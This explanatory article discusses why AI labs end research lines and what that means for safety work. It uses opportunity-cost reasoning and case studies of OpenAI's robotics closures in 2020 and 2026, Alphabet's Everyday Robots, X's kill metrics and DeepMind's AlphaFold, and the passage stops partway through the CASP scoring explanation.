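# Why AI labs abandon research lines and what that means for safety work

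## What a research line is and how a lab decides to end one

An AI lab is an organisation, usually a company, that trains advanced AI models and does research on them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the largest. A research line is sustained work on one question or method, such as teaching a robot hand to manipulate objects or predicting the shapes of proteins. It may continue after the team working on it is disbanded. Labs regularly end research lines. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, and later closures at OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have affected robotics, biology and AI safety research.

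A closure occurs when a lab decides to end a team or research line, whether it dismisses the staff, reassigns them or moves them to another company. If the lab spreads the staff and their duties across its other teams, the closure is an absorption. Absorptions are hard for outsiders to judge because everyone may keep their job and every task may still be assigned to someone.

Much of the dispute over closures concerns safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, by studying the numbers passing through the network as well as the answers it produces. Long-horizon safety research is aimed at future, more capable systems, and its results may take years to appear or become testable. Until someone builds the system a method is meant to control, researchers can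 test the method only on weaker systems, and a method that works on those may not work on the more capable one.

### Four events behind one headline

A headline about a lab "shutting down" its work on a subject can refer to any of four events: the lab dissolves a team, researchers drop a method, a leader leaves, or the lab moves a responsibility to another group. These events have different causes and do different kinds of damage, but all four can happen within a few weeks and be reported as a single shutdown.

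A research line can continue after a lab dissolves the team working on it. Dissolving the team ends its budget, its manager's authority and its members' daily contact, but the line goes on if they run the same experiments in other departments. It will probably have less protection there, because their new managers have other goals to meet. A line can also end without any announcement if the team keeps its name and its page on the company website but its members work on product launches instead.

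Dropping a method is, at least in form, a scientific judgement. Interpretability researchers who give up one tool because a simpler one does better on the same tests still work on interpretability, and their lab may spend as much on the subject as before. If they publish the comparison, outsiders can check it, but they cannot check whether it was the real reason for the decision.

A leader usually chooses to leave, although the lab's earlier decisions may have provoked the departure. The team loses the leader's knowledge and bargaining power. Someone has to argue for the team's share when managers allocate chips, and a successor with less standing may lose that argument a few months later. A resignation can therefore cause a closure, result from it, or do neither, so it matters which came first.

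When a lab dissolves a team and passes its duties to another group, it can announce that the work continues, which is true of the duties even if the team's research line has ended. Suppose the team tested each new model for dangerous abilities before release and also studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Another group takes over the tests because they have a deadline, but nobody picks up the study, which has none.

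### Chips and senior researchers

Labs ration compute (computing power, mostly time on specialised chips) among their teams. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes those figures from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, where Anthropic wrote that its ability to develop frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Money alone does not secure the supply, because Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also need chips for their own AI products.

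*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the most recent public estimate of how OpenAI divides its compute. In 2025 the split was roughly even between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for users. R&D had a larger share in 2024, at about $5 billion compared with about $2 billion for inference. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that $5 billion went to the final training runs that produced released models, and the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Research lines draw on this R&D compute, so a safety team competes for chips with people testing ideas for the next model as well as with paying customers.

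The 2024 figures are uncertain. They come from documents that investors saw in September of that year, when the last quarter was still a projection. Epoch AI added "training" and "research" together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. Epoch AI's categories also don't separate safety research from the rest. Labs also differ. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

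Compute is scarce at AI labs even though the total is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. Half of the later capacity is more than twice all of the earlier capacity, so R&D almost certainly gained chips even as its share fell. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has risen even faster, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Demand still exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and judged that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. The shortage is uneven, and brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting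 Out Servers They Don’t Need* see some startups trying to shed capacity. But when a team at a large lab loses its chips, they have usually gone to somebody who wanted them more, even though the lab has more chips than ever.

Labs spend less on senior researchers than on chips, but the researchers are harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's accounts, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-compute costs. Software now does part of the work that junior staff used to do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If that is right, automation makes experienced judgement more valuable and also raises the demand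 for chips, since each researcher can start more experiments. Senior researchers also have leverage over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. They also change employers, and Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions between labs with more compute and labs with less.

After a lab closes an alignment research line, the chips it used can train a product model the next day at no loss, but a researcher who has spent six years on alignment may do the new job badly or resign. A lab that counts both chips and researchers as freed capacity will overestimate what it gains.

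### The decision as opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a research line is the value of the best other use of the same chips and people. A lab that wants the most value from limited resources ends a line when that other use looks more valuable, even if the line's own prospects have not changed.

Suppose a research line produces 3 units of value per unit of compute, and a rival project would produce 2. The line uses 10 units of compute, so it produces 30 units of value where the rival would produce 20, and the lab keeps the line. Then somebody finds a better way to train models, and the rival's value rises to 10 per unit of compute. The line still produces 30, but the lab cuts it because the same compute would now produce 100 in the rival project.

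A closure under this rule is not evidence that the research line had failed. Researchers who say their work was going well and managers who say it was no longer a priority may both be telling the truth. To find the reason for a closure, one needs to know what else the lab could have done with the chips at the time, which the lab often has not published.

The example assumes that each unit of compute is worth 10 in the rival project, however many units it receives. But most projects have diminishing returns. If the rival's next unit were worth 10 at first, then 6, then 2, the lab would stop moving chips once the value fell below 3, and a reduced version of the old line would remain. Full closure therefore needs another explanation. The rival may be able to use all the compute the lab can give it, which is plausible in a field where demand for compute exceeds supply. The old line may need a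 minimum number of people and chips to achieve anything, or managers may want fewer projects to supervise. Restarting is also difficult, because a lab that returns to a subject must hire again and relearn what the old team knew. If the rival's advantage looks temporary, the lab may do better to keep a small team on the old line.

### Why long safety work fares badly

Long-horizon safety research enters this comparison with two handicaps: its benefits come late, and many of them go to people outside the lab. The standard formula for the present value of a future benefit covers both:

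present value = share counted × benefit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

As an illustration, a benefit of 100 that arrives in five years is worth about 78 to a lab today at a discount rate of 5%, if the lab captures all of it. At a rate of 20%, if the lab captures only a fifth, the benefit is worth about 8. A lab might apply a high rate because its capital is expensive, because it may not exist in five years, or because a change in how people build models could make the result useless. It might capture only a fifth because a method that prevents accidents also protects competitors' customers and the public, who pay the lab nothing.

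The lab's small share of the benefit lowers the safety result's value more than the high discount rate does. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% while counting the whole benefit lowers the value from 78 to 40. Keeping the rate at 5% and counting only a fifth of the benefit lowers it to 16. With both changes, the value is about 8. A product improvement with a total benefit of only 10, which arrives in one year and goes entirely to the lab, is worth 8.3 at the 20% rate, slightly more than the safety result with ten times the total benefit.

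Expectations of fast progress complicate this calculation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and on that timetable a five-year study started now would finish more than three years too late to inform the system's design. OpenAI says an automated researcher could also do alignment research, which gives a lab a reason to postpone slow human work and let machines do it faster. The objection is that somebody must first be able to tell whether the system's alignment research is sound, which is one of the problems long-horizon research exists to solve. People who disagree about closing these lines often disagree more about this point than about discount rates.

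A lab may also value safety for reasons that the formula leaves out. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Its purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the formula, such a lab should count more than the fifth it can sell. Founders' convictions, fear of regulation and the wish to recruit researchers who care about safety can also lead a lab to value safety more. But none of these reserves a fixed number of chips for safety work, and managers who set compute budgets quarterly compare it with product work again each quarter.

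The pattern is older than AI. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) distinguished exploring new possibilities, through search, experiment and discovery, from exploiting methods that already work, by refining them and applying them efficiently. Both need the same scarce resources, and organisations tend to underinvest in exploration because exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably. March also modelled an organisation whose members learn from its shared beliefs, while those beliefs shift toward the views of members who have been right more often. The organisation ended up knowing more when members conformed slowly, because unusual ideas lasted long enough for others to learn from them.

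Some safety work is exploitation, such as running a fixed set of tests on every new model. Searching for an entirely new kind of model is exploration, whether or not it improves safety. Long-horizon safety research is also exploration, so it is subject to the bias against exploration that March described, and it has the further disadvantage that its benefits go largely to others. A large R&D budget does not necessarily mean that a lab does much exploration, because R&D includes a good deal of refinement. Many scaling experiments, for example, test how far a known method will scale.

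### Questions for every case

The opportunity-cost rule describes how a lab would decide if it compared its options carefully. Quarrels, fashions and mistakes also affect real decisions. Five questions help to tell these influences apart.

- Who decided? A chief executive, a research director and the team itself have different information and different interests.
- On what stated ground? Companies and former employees often give different reasons, so it matters who is speaking and whether they speak under their own name.
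- By what test? The lab may have measured the line against a rival, against closing criteria fixed in advance, or against nothing that it has made public.
- With what notice? A team with six months can finish experiments and hand over its data; a team with a day cannot.
- What survived? The people, the code, the method, the duty and the original question can each go to a different place, and some of them may go nowhere.

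## OpenAI's robotics team, closed in 2020 and rebuilt from 2025

OpenAI has closed two robotics teams. It closed the first in October 2020, a year after the team's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. It then built a second team, which grew quickly from 2025, and closed it in November 2026. Both times, the company gave technical reasons and outsiders pointed to money. Because OpenAI returned to robotics between the two closures, one can check which of the obstacles it named in 2021 had been removed, and by whom.

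### A hand trained in simulation

A robot that learns by trial and error needs more practice than a physical machine can provide, so OpenAI's team trained its controller, the program that chooses the hand's movements, entirely in simulation. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcomes of its actions. The controller gained points for bringing the cube closer to a target position and lost 20 points for dropping it. But no simulator reproduces friction, weight and delay exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation often fails on the real hand.

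Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, got round this by training on many different simulations instead of one accurate one. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, started from a single simulation matched to measurements of the real hand. Each condition, such as the cube's size or the strength of gravity, had a lower and an upper limit, which were equal at first. The training program then repeatedly set one condition to one of its limits, drew the others at random from their ranges, and recorded how well the controller did. If the average over enough runs beat a threshold, the program moved that limit outward. If the average fell below a second, lower threshold, the program moved the limit back in. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36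 to 158 grams.

The researchers expected that no controller could memorise a separate solution for so many conditions, and that one with a memory would instead learn to adapt to each hand and cube. Their simulation tests support this. The controller took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds for later flips, and it slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory partway through.

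The hand did not work out how to solve the puzzle. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 moves: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The team started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as the reverse, ten times for each controller. It measured how widely the simulations varied by averaging the logarithms of the ranges:

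breadth = (1/d) × Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

Here d is the number of conditions, and a higher figure means more variation.

| Training | How the system read the cube's faces | Breadth | Mean successful moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | −0.57 at most | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
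| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 0.47 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same controller as in the row above | Cameras only | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Press accounts, including VentureBeat's, gave the hand's success rate as 20% to 60%. Those are the best controller's rates on two different tasks, 20% on the full scramble and 60% on the half. Both rest on very few trials, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Both also depend on a cube with electronics inside it, and the hand never finished a full scramble with cameras alone.

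The two controllers that trained for two weeks make the fairest comparison, because they had the same computing power. Automatic ranges doubled the number of successful moves, but neither controller got halfway through the task. The larger gains came with months of training at four times the scale, on 64 Nvidia V100 chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. That training included roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice.

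### The closure and its disclosure

OpenAI decided to end its robotics research in October 2020 but did not announce the decision. The news came out nine months later on a podcast, when the host asked Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the robotics team, why he had chosen to work on robotics. His answer included the words "I disbanded the robotics team," according to the transcript (Weights & Biases, *What could make AI conscious?*). Oitzman (2021) reported the news to the robotics trade in July 2021, in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*.

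An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to VentureBeat that "last October we decided not to pursue further robotics research" and said the company had moved the team to other projects. The spokesperson's reason was that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, had brought faster progress in reinforcement learning. In that technique, people judge a model's outputs, and their judgements serve as the reward.

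Zaremba did not give this reason on the podcast. In its statement, the company treated the robot hand as a way to study reinforcement learning that had been overtaken by a better one. Zaremba treated robotics as a goal that OpenAI could not yet reach at a reasonable cost. Both accounts may be true, but they imply different conditions for a return to robotics. Zaremba also mentioned that OpenAI's work on human feedback had begun as safety research and turned out to make models more capable. If the company's account is right, closing the robotics team helped a method that came out of alignment research.

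### Zaremba's reasons

Zaremba's main complaint was the shortage of data. OpenAI made rapid progress wherever it had plenty of data, and robotics had little. The team had hoped to get very far by combining reinforcement learning with data it generated in simulation, but by 2021 Zaremba no longer thought this was enough.

The alternative was pretraining, or training a model on a large body of existing data before adapting it to particular tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, learned by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and could then attempt many tasks straight away. Zaremba said that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" and that other techniques could follow it. Zaremba offered no measurement to support the figure, which was a manner of speaking. By contrast, the hand's controller started with no knowledge and could handle one object after 13,000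 simulated years of training.

Robotics also had too many unsolved problems at once, and Zaremba preferred fields with one or two. He thought that a model that understood video very well would be much easier to train to handle objects. Such a model would need orders of magnitude more compute than a text model, and it would probably be too large to run easily in real time. The 2019 controller was a small network that chose a movement every 80 milliseconds. Zaremba also said that OpenAI had started all sorts of projects in its early days without a clear idea of what it wanted to build.

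The last reason was OpenAI's purpose, which was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Had it been a robotics company, Zaremba said, "we would just continue". He still believed in the team's approach and called the decision hard, so the closure fits the opportunity-cost rule. His account deserves weight because he made the decision and had a strong motive to say that the research had run its course.

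It also changes how to read the complaint about data. When the podcast's host asked how a robotics company should proceed, Zaremba recommended finding a simple task with a big enough market, hiring many people to operate robots, recording a million movements and training a model on them. So OpenAI could have paid to collect robot data in 2020 but was unwilling to.

### Cost and Microsoft

VentureBeat suggested the closure might reflect commercial pressure. Robotics requires a lot of capital, and several well-known ventures had struggled. Rethink Robotics shut down after failing to find a buyer, and Honda retired its Asimo robot after more than a decade. Meanwhile, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for rights to sell some of its technology. In late 2020 it announced an exclusive licence for GPT-3, so OpenAI had a paying customer for its language models but not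 for its robot hand.

The timing fits, but VentureBeat offered no other evidence. GPUs are unlikely to have been the main expense, since 64 V100s were a modest allotment even for the time. The CPU cores, the fragile robot hardware and the salaries probably cost more. The paper has 18 authors, and the language-model projects needed people who could run large-scale reinforcement learning.

The two explanations are hard to separate because text had both the most data and a customer. A company under no financial pressure might have kept a few people on the robot hand. OpenAI kept nobody, which suggests that money or management attention mattered somewhat more than Zaremba's account implies.

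### The return

OpenAI first returned to robotics by working with other companies. It invested in the robot maker 1X in 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to develop AI models for the startup Figure's humanoid robots. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, also dates the new in-house team to 2024. The team's expansion became visible in January 2025, when OpenAI advertised robotics jobs. In February, Figure ended the partnership so that it could develop its own models.

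That month OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data. By January 2026 the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size and employed about 100 data collectors in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider investigation. OpenAI was also planning a second laboratory. This is close to what Zaremba had recommended to a hypothetical robotics company five years earlier.

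At the end of May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced "OpenAI Robotics" and called for applicants. By 19 September the company's website listed 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May. According to 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), they included posts for a gear designer, supply-chain managers and a commercial lawyer. One advertisement described OpenAI as "a growing hardware company". 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工* also reports a warehouse with a 14,000-ampere power supply and a motor of OpenAI's own design. In October, Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026) reported that Altman considered the robot's "brain" a harder problem than its body.

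### Sora and the ranking of projects

The new robotics effort drew on Sora, OpenAI's video-generation model. To produce realistic video, a model has to learn something about how objects move and collide. In 2021, Zaremba had named strong video models as one way back into robotics. OpenAI told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers still assumed that building on models such as Sora was the best way forward.

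Altman told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and in 2026 OpenAI stopped offering video generation, including Sora. Greg Brockman explained the decision in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The two applications OpenAI ranked highest were a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks. Brockman said the company would not have enough compute even for those two, and that deciding how to divide it was becoming more painful.

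Besides a project's rank, Brockman considered whether it could use the same underlying model as everything else. Sora was on what he called a different branch of the "tech tree" from the GPT series, and keeping up two branches was very hard with limited compute. OpenAI kept image generation because it was built on the GPT architecture, so any improvement to the core model helped it too. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating in this way.

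Brockman said that some Sora research continued for the sake of robotics, which he said would clearly be transformative but was still partly at the research stage. The robotics team therefore depended on a line of research that the company had otherwise given up, and it was safe only as long as the GPT models could not do the same job.

### The second closure

On 13 November 2026 Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined Brockman's Applied organisation. OpenAI described the absorption as a way to speed up robotics. Its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly, at least in tests, so it no longer saw a need for a separate team. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon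 University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI considered robotics "no longer a special problem".

宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, counted 166 days from Altman's announcement to the closure. The venture was less impulsive than that number suggests, because the data laboratory had been running for well over a year. Still, the closure seems to have been sudden. OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week, and Shao found it empty.

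The best public evidence for OpenAI's reasoning is a test that Nvidia published in October. An agent running GPT-6 Astra, with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 74.8% of a set of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects. The best specialised robot model completed 51%. GPT-6 Astra still scored 66.3% when it generated the robot's actions directly, according to 宋.

But these results come from simulation, and OpenAI's own first team had shown how much can go wrong in moving from a simulator to a real hand. GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force, according to 虎嗅. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a giant model in a distant data centre responds too slowly and unreliably for a factory, and cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says that companies working on factory floors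 collect data about each site that no general dataset contains. The Nvidia result is good evidence that a general model can plan a robot's task, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can do without specialists in touch and movement.

Money may again have been a factor. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter, and it was seeking new funding ahead of a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Robotics companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same advances. Figure, OpenAI's former partner, had arranged to use up to 100,000 chips to train its robot models. Zaremba's remark about the 2020 closure, that a robotics company would have continued, also applies to 2026.

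### What had changed since 2021

Pretraining has made the most difference of the missing components on Zaremba's list, and OpenAI supplied it. The GPT models that now control robots in tests came out of the programme that the company favoured when it closed the first robotics team. That is the best argument for the closure, but keeping a few people working on a robot hand would hardly have delayed GPT-4, so it is a better argument for shrinking the team than for closing it.

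OpenAI had to pay people to produce the data, which it could have started doing on a smaller scale in 2020. The Sora team produced video models, but OpenAI changed course before publicly showing what they could do for its robots. 虎嗅 infers from the job advertisements that OpenAI would get around the speed problem by having a large model plan while a small, fast system handled the motors.

It is harder to measure what OpenAI lost because of the gap. Zaremba said that the first team's work had given other projects plenty of insights, and the team shared its training software with OpenAI's project on the video game Dota 2. Knowledge of a particular machine is less durable. In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues took a controller that their own team had built for an earlier experiment, in which the hand turned a block, and reran it on their current equipment. It averaged 4.0 successful turns in a row,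 down from 18.8 in the original test, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed. If performance could fall that much while the same group was still at work, a team starting several years later would have had to learn most of what there was to know about its hardware afresh. OpenAI relied on Figure for robot bodies until Figure left, and afterwards it was offering robotics staff base salaries of up to $500,000.

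The second closure puts some of that knowledge at risk again, although the work goes on. In 2019 one team improved the hand, the simulator and the controller together, and the paper credits its results to that combination. The people doing equivalent work now report to two different executives. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, said the company was still doing robotics research and had 15 robotics jobs open. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) compares this with more than 800 vacancies across OpenAI. Altman has promised a first public demonstration of the humanoid in 2027.

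## Two closures at Alphabet: Everyday Robots and the AlphaFold team

OpenAI stopped work on its robot hand in 2020, partly because it lacked data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already collecting robot data with real machines working in its offices, which was an expensive method. Alphabet closed that project, Everyday Robots, in January 2023 to save money. By the summer of 2026, its AI lab, Google DeepMind, had also broken up the team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold had won a demanding outside test more than five years earlier. Alphabet published no comparable test of Everyday Robots.

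### A hundred robots in the office

In January 2016 Hans Peter Brøndmo, a technology entrepreneur, joined X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, to find a use for the staff and technology of nine robot companies that Google had bought. X expected each of its "moonshots" to combine a problem affecting hundreds of millions of people with a breakthrough technology and a radical solution. To address ageing populations and a shortage of workers, Brøndmo proposed a robot that could learn to help with everyday tasks. Climateer Invest's *Inside Google’s 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* (2024) reprints the opening of his later Wired essay, where he recalled expecting the work to take a long time and cost billions of dollars.

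By late 2021 the project had more than 100 prototypes, each with one arm on a wheeled base. They sorted rubbish, wiped café tables with a squeegee, pushed in chairs and opened meeting-room doors to check whether the rooms needed tidying. In *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab*, Brøndmo (2021) stressed that the same machine could change tasks without a rebuild or much new code. In 2022 the team added a language model, so that a robot would fetch food when someone told it they were hungry. In *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, Morris (2023) noted that this version was far from ready for consumers. A change in the lighting or in the shape of a crisp packet could still make it fail.

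### Learning from real machines

In 2016 a robot needed the equivalent of four months' practice to pick up small objects three times out of four. By 2021, according to Brøndmo, a robot could learn to open doors with a 90% success rate in less than a day of real-world practice. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the tasks differ and the single day excludes practice in simulation. Extracts from Brøndmo's essay in Slashdot's *What a Google Exec Learned After 7 Years* mention more than 240 million simulated robots in 2021. Still, copying a simulated robot is much cheaper than building a real one, so the saving in real-world practice was valuable.

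The project's most thorough published experiment was on sorting waste. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), a joint paper by Everyday Robots and Google's robotics group, describes 23 robots that worked in three office buildings over 24 months. The system learned by reinforcement learning, first in simulation and then on the real machines. Input from existing image-recognition software helped it handle unfamiliar objects. The researchers then ran 4,800 trials on 240 arrangements of waste bins. In two years the fleet gathered 9,527 hours of experience, equal to about 13 months of continuous work by one robot. OpenAI's hand had about 12,000 times as much practice in simulation.

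Researchers elsewhere in Google also used the machines to run two models, RT-1 and its successor, RT-2. RT-1 turned camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it handled more than 700 tasks. Its training data came from 13 robots, which recorded over 130,000 examples in 17 months, according to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). That is about an eighth of the million movements that OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba advised a robotics company to record. RT-2 also learned from web data, so it could use knowledge that was not in the robot data. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists 51 authors, of whom 46 were from Google's robotics group, four from its Brain research team and one from Everyday Robots. The learning research survived Alphabet's closure of Everyday Robots largely because it was already based elsewhere.

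### The closure in January 2023

Alphabet announced on 20 January 2023 that it would lay off about 12,000 people, 6% of its workforce. Its profit had fallen by 21% in 2022, to $60 billion, and activist investors were demanding cuts. Its speculative ventures, including Everyday Robots, had lost about $6.1 billion that year. In late February, *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) reported that the project had more than 200 staff and described it as one of the few that Alphabet had disbanded.

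Closing the project saved little at first compared with those losses. Alphabet published no budget for it, but if each of 200 employees cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $80 million, about 1.3% of the $6.1 billion loss. The robots, at perhaps tens of thousands of dollars each, would add a one-time cost of a few million dollars. But Alphabet avoided much larger spending later, since Brøndmo expected to need billions.

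According to Brøndmo's essay, Google cited cost as its reason for closing Everyday Robots, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release gave Google an urgent use for money and AI researchers, so opportunity cost is a plausible part of the explanation, although Google did not cite it. Brøndmo knew how expensive and slow the project was, but he still wrote that "everyone involved was shocked".

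An anonymous former employee said Everyday Robots never settled whether it was advanced research or a product for sale. The staffing fits this account, since the project published machine learning research, employed people to oversee customer operations, and worked with a resident dancer on choreography for the robots. The former employee did not blame a lack of progress, and thought a team with the right focus could have had a meaningful product in five years.

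The disagreement was also technical. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) summarises Brøndmo's account, in which some researchers wanted to combine AI with hand-written instructions, which would give the best short-term results. Others, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, wanted "end-to-end" learning, in which a robot receives a general task and works out for itself how to do it. A company with a product to sell would probably choose the hybrid, while a research laboratory might reasonably prefer Page's approach. Brøndmo came to believe that end-to-end learning needed data from many thousands of robots, perhaps millions, but his fleet had about a hundred. If he was right, Everyday Robots could not have reached Page's goal at anywhere near its existing size, which is a better reason to close it than the need to cut costs in one bad year.

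Brøndmo's estimate looks weaker now, because general models have supplied some of the knowledge he expected robots to collect. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new robot in a few hours. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it is still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. A week later Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited this robotics work to staff as an example of the lab's "field-defining breakthroughs".

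Accounts of what happened to the project differ mainly in tone. Its marketing director said in 2023 that part of the team and some of the technology would join Google Research. Brøndmo wrote that the robots and "a small number of people" eventually went to Google DeepMind, which Google created in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team. The X laboratory's own page, *Everyday Robots*, labels the outcome "Graduated to Google/2023" and adds that the hardware and insights still support robotics research there. That label is fair for the robots but strange for a staff of more than 200, most of whom, by Brøndmo's account, did not go with them.

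### Closing criteria at X

X tries to make such decisions less arbitrary by having each team agree on "kill metrics" when a project starts. These are milestones with deadlines, and missing them is a signal to stop. Hannun (2016), in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, explained that people judge more clearly before they have put money and feeling into the work, and that the milestones also push them to tackle the riskiest part early instead of an easy part that feels like progress.

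Kathy Hannun led Foghorn, an X project that made liquid fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, so the open question was cost. In the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, a fuel could compete at $8 for the equivalent of a gallon of petrol. The team allowed $3 for distribution, marketing and profit:

$8 at the pump − $3 for other costs = $5 for production

Foghorn therefore had to reach a production cost of $5 within five years. The team spent half its effort estimating costs, with help from a chemical engineer who had modelled oil refineries. By August 2015 the team saw a way to bring the cost down to between $8 and $16, but it still needed a cheap source of hydrogen. According to *Foghorn*, an account written from the team's point of view, the most promising source would take more than five years and a great deal of capital to develop. The team stopped in January 2016, after two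 years, when the likely cost was about $15. Meanwhile the price of petrol had dropped to about $3, as Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* notes. X published the research that year so that others could build on it, and it is still available in X's *The Foghorn Collection*.

The number alone was not enough to decide the matter, because three of the five years remained. Hannun had to forecast that the team would miss its target, and she found it hard to rule out an imminent breakthrough. She gives a production cost of $5 as the condition for continuing, while *Foghorn* describes a starting target of $8 with a path to $5, and the most optimistic 2015 estimate did reach $8. Still, having a number let the team argue about the price of hydrogen, on which outside experts had useful opinions, instead of about its own enthusiasm.

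X probably did not use this practice to close Everyday Robots. Google's stated reason was cost, and Brøndmo's essay mentions no missed milestone. People would also have been less shocked if they had known they were about to miss one. X's *Bringing Moonshots to Market* describes a process that filters projects on evidence, but Everyday Robots had begun moving out of X in November 2021, more than a year before it closed. Everyday Robots may still have had internal targets.

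Such targets would have been hard to write because the project's purpose was unsettled. A research project could sensibly be measured by the robots' success rate on tasks they had not practised. A product would need something closer to Foghorn's calculation, such as the cost of wiping a table compared with a cleaner's wages. With a hundred prototypes and 200 people behind them, the project would surely have failed the product test in 2023, but it might have passed the research test.

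### AlphaFold and the CASP test

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years, and since the 1970s researchers have tried to predict it from the amino-acid sequence alone. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, began developing AlphaFold in 2018. It trained a model on amino-acid sequences and on shapes that laboratories had already determined, and the model could then predict a protein's shape accurately in minutes or hours.

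The field already had a way to check such predictions. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet released. The organisers then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. A model cannot do well by memorising published answers, and its developers cannot pick the examples that suit them. CASP's standard score, the global distance test, lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids fall close to their true positions:

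score = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their correct positions, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A perfect prediction scores 100.

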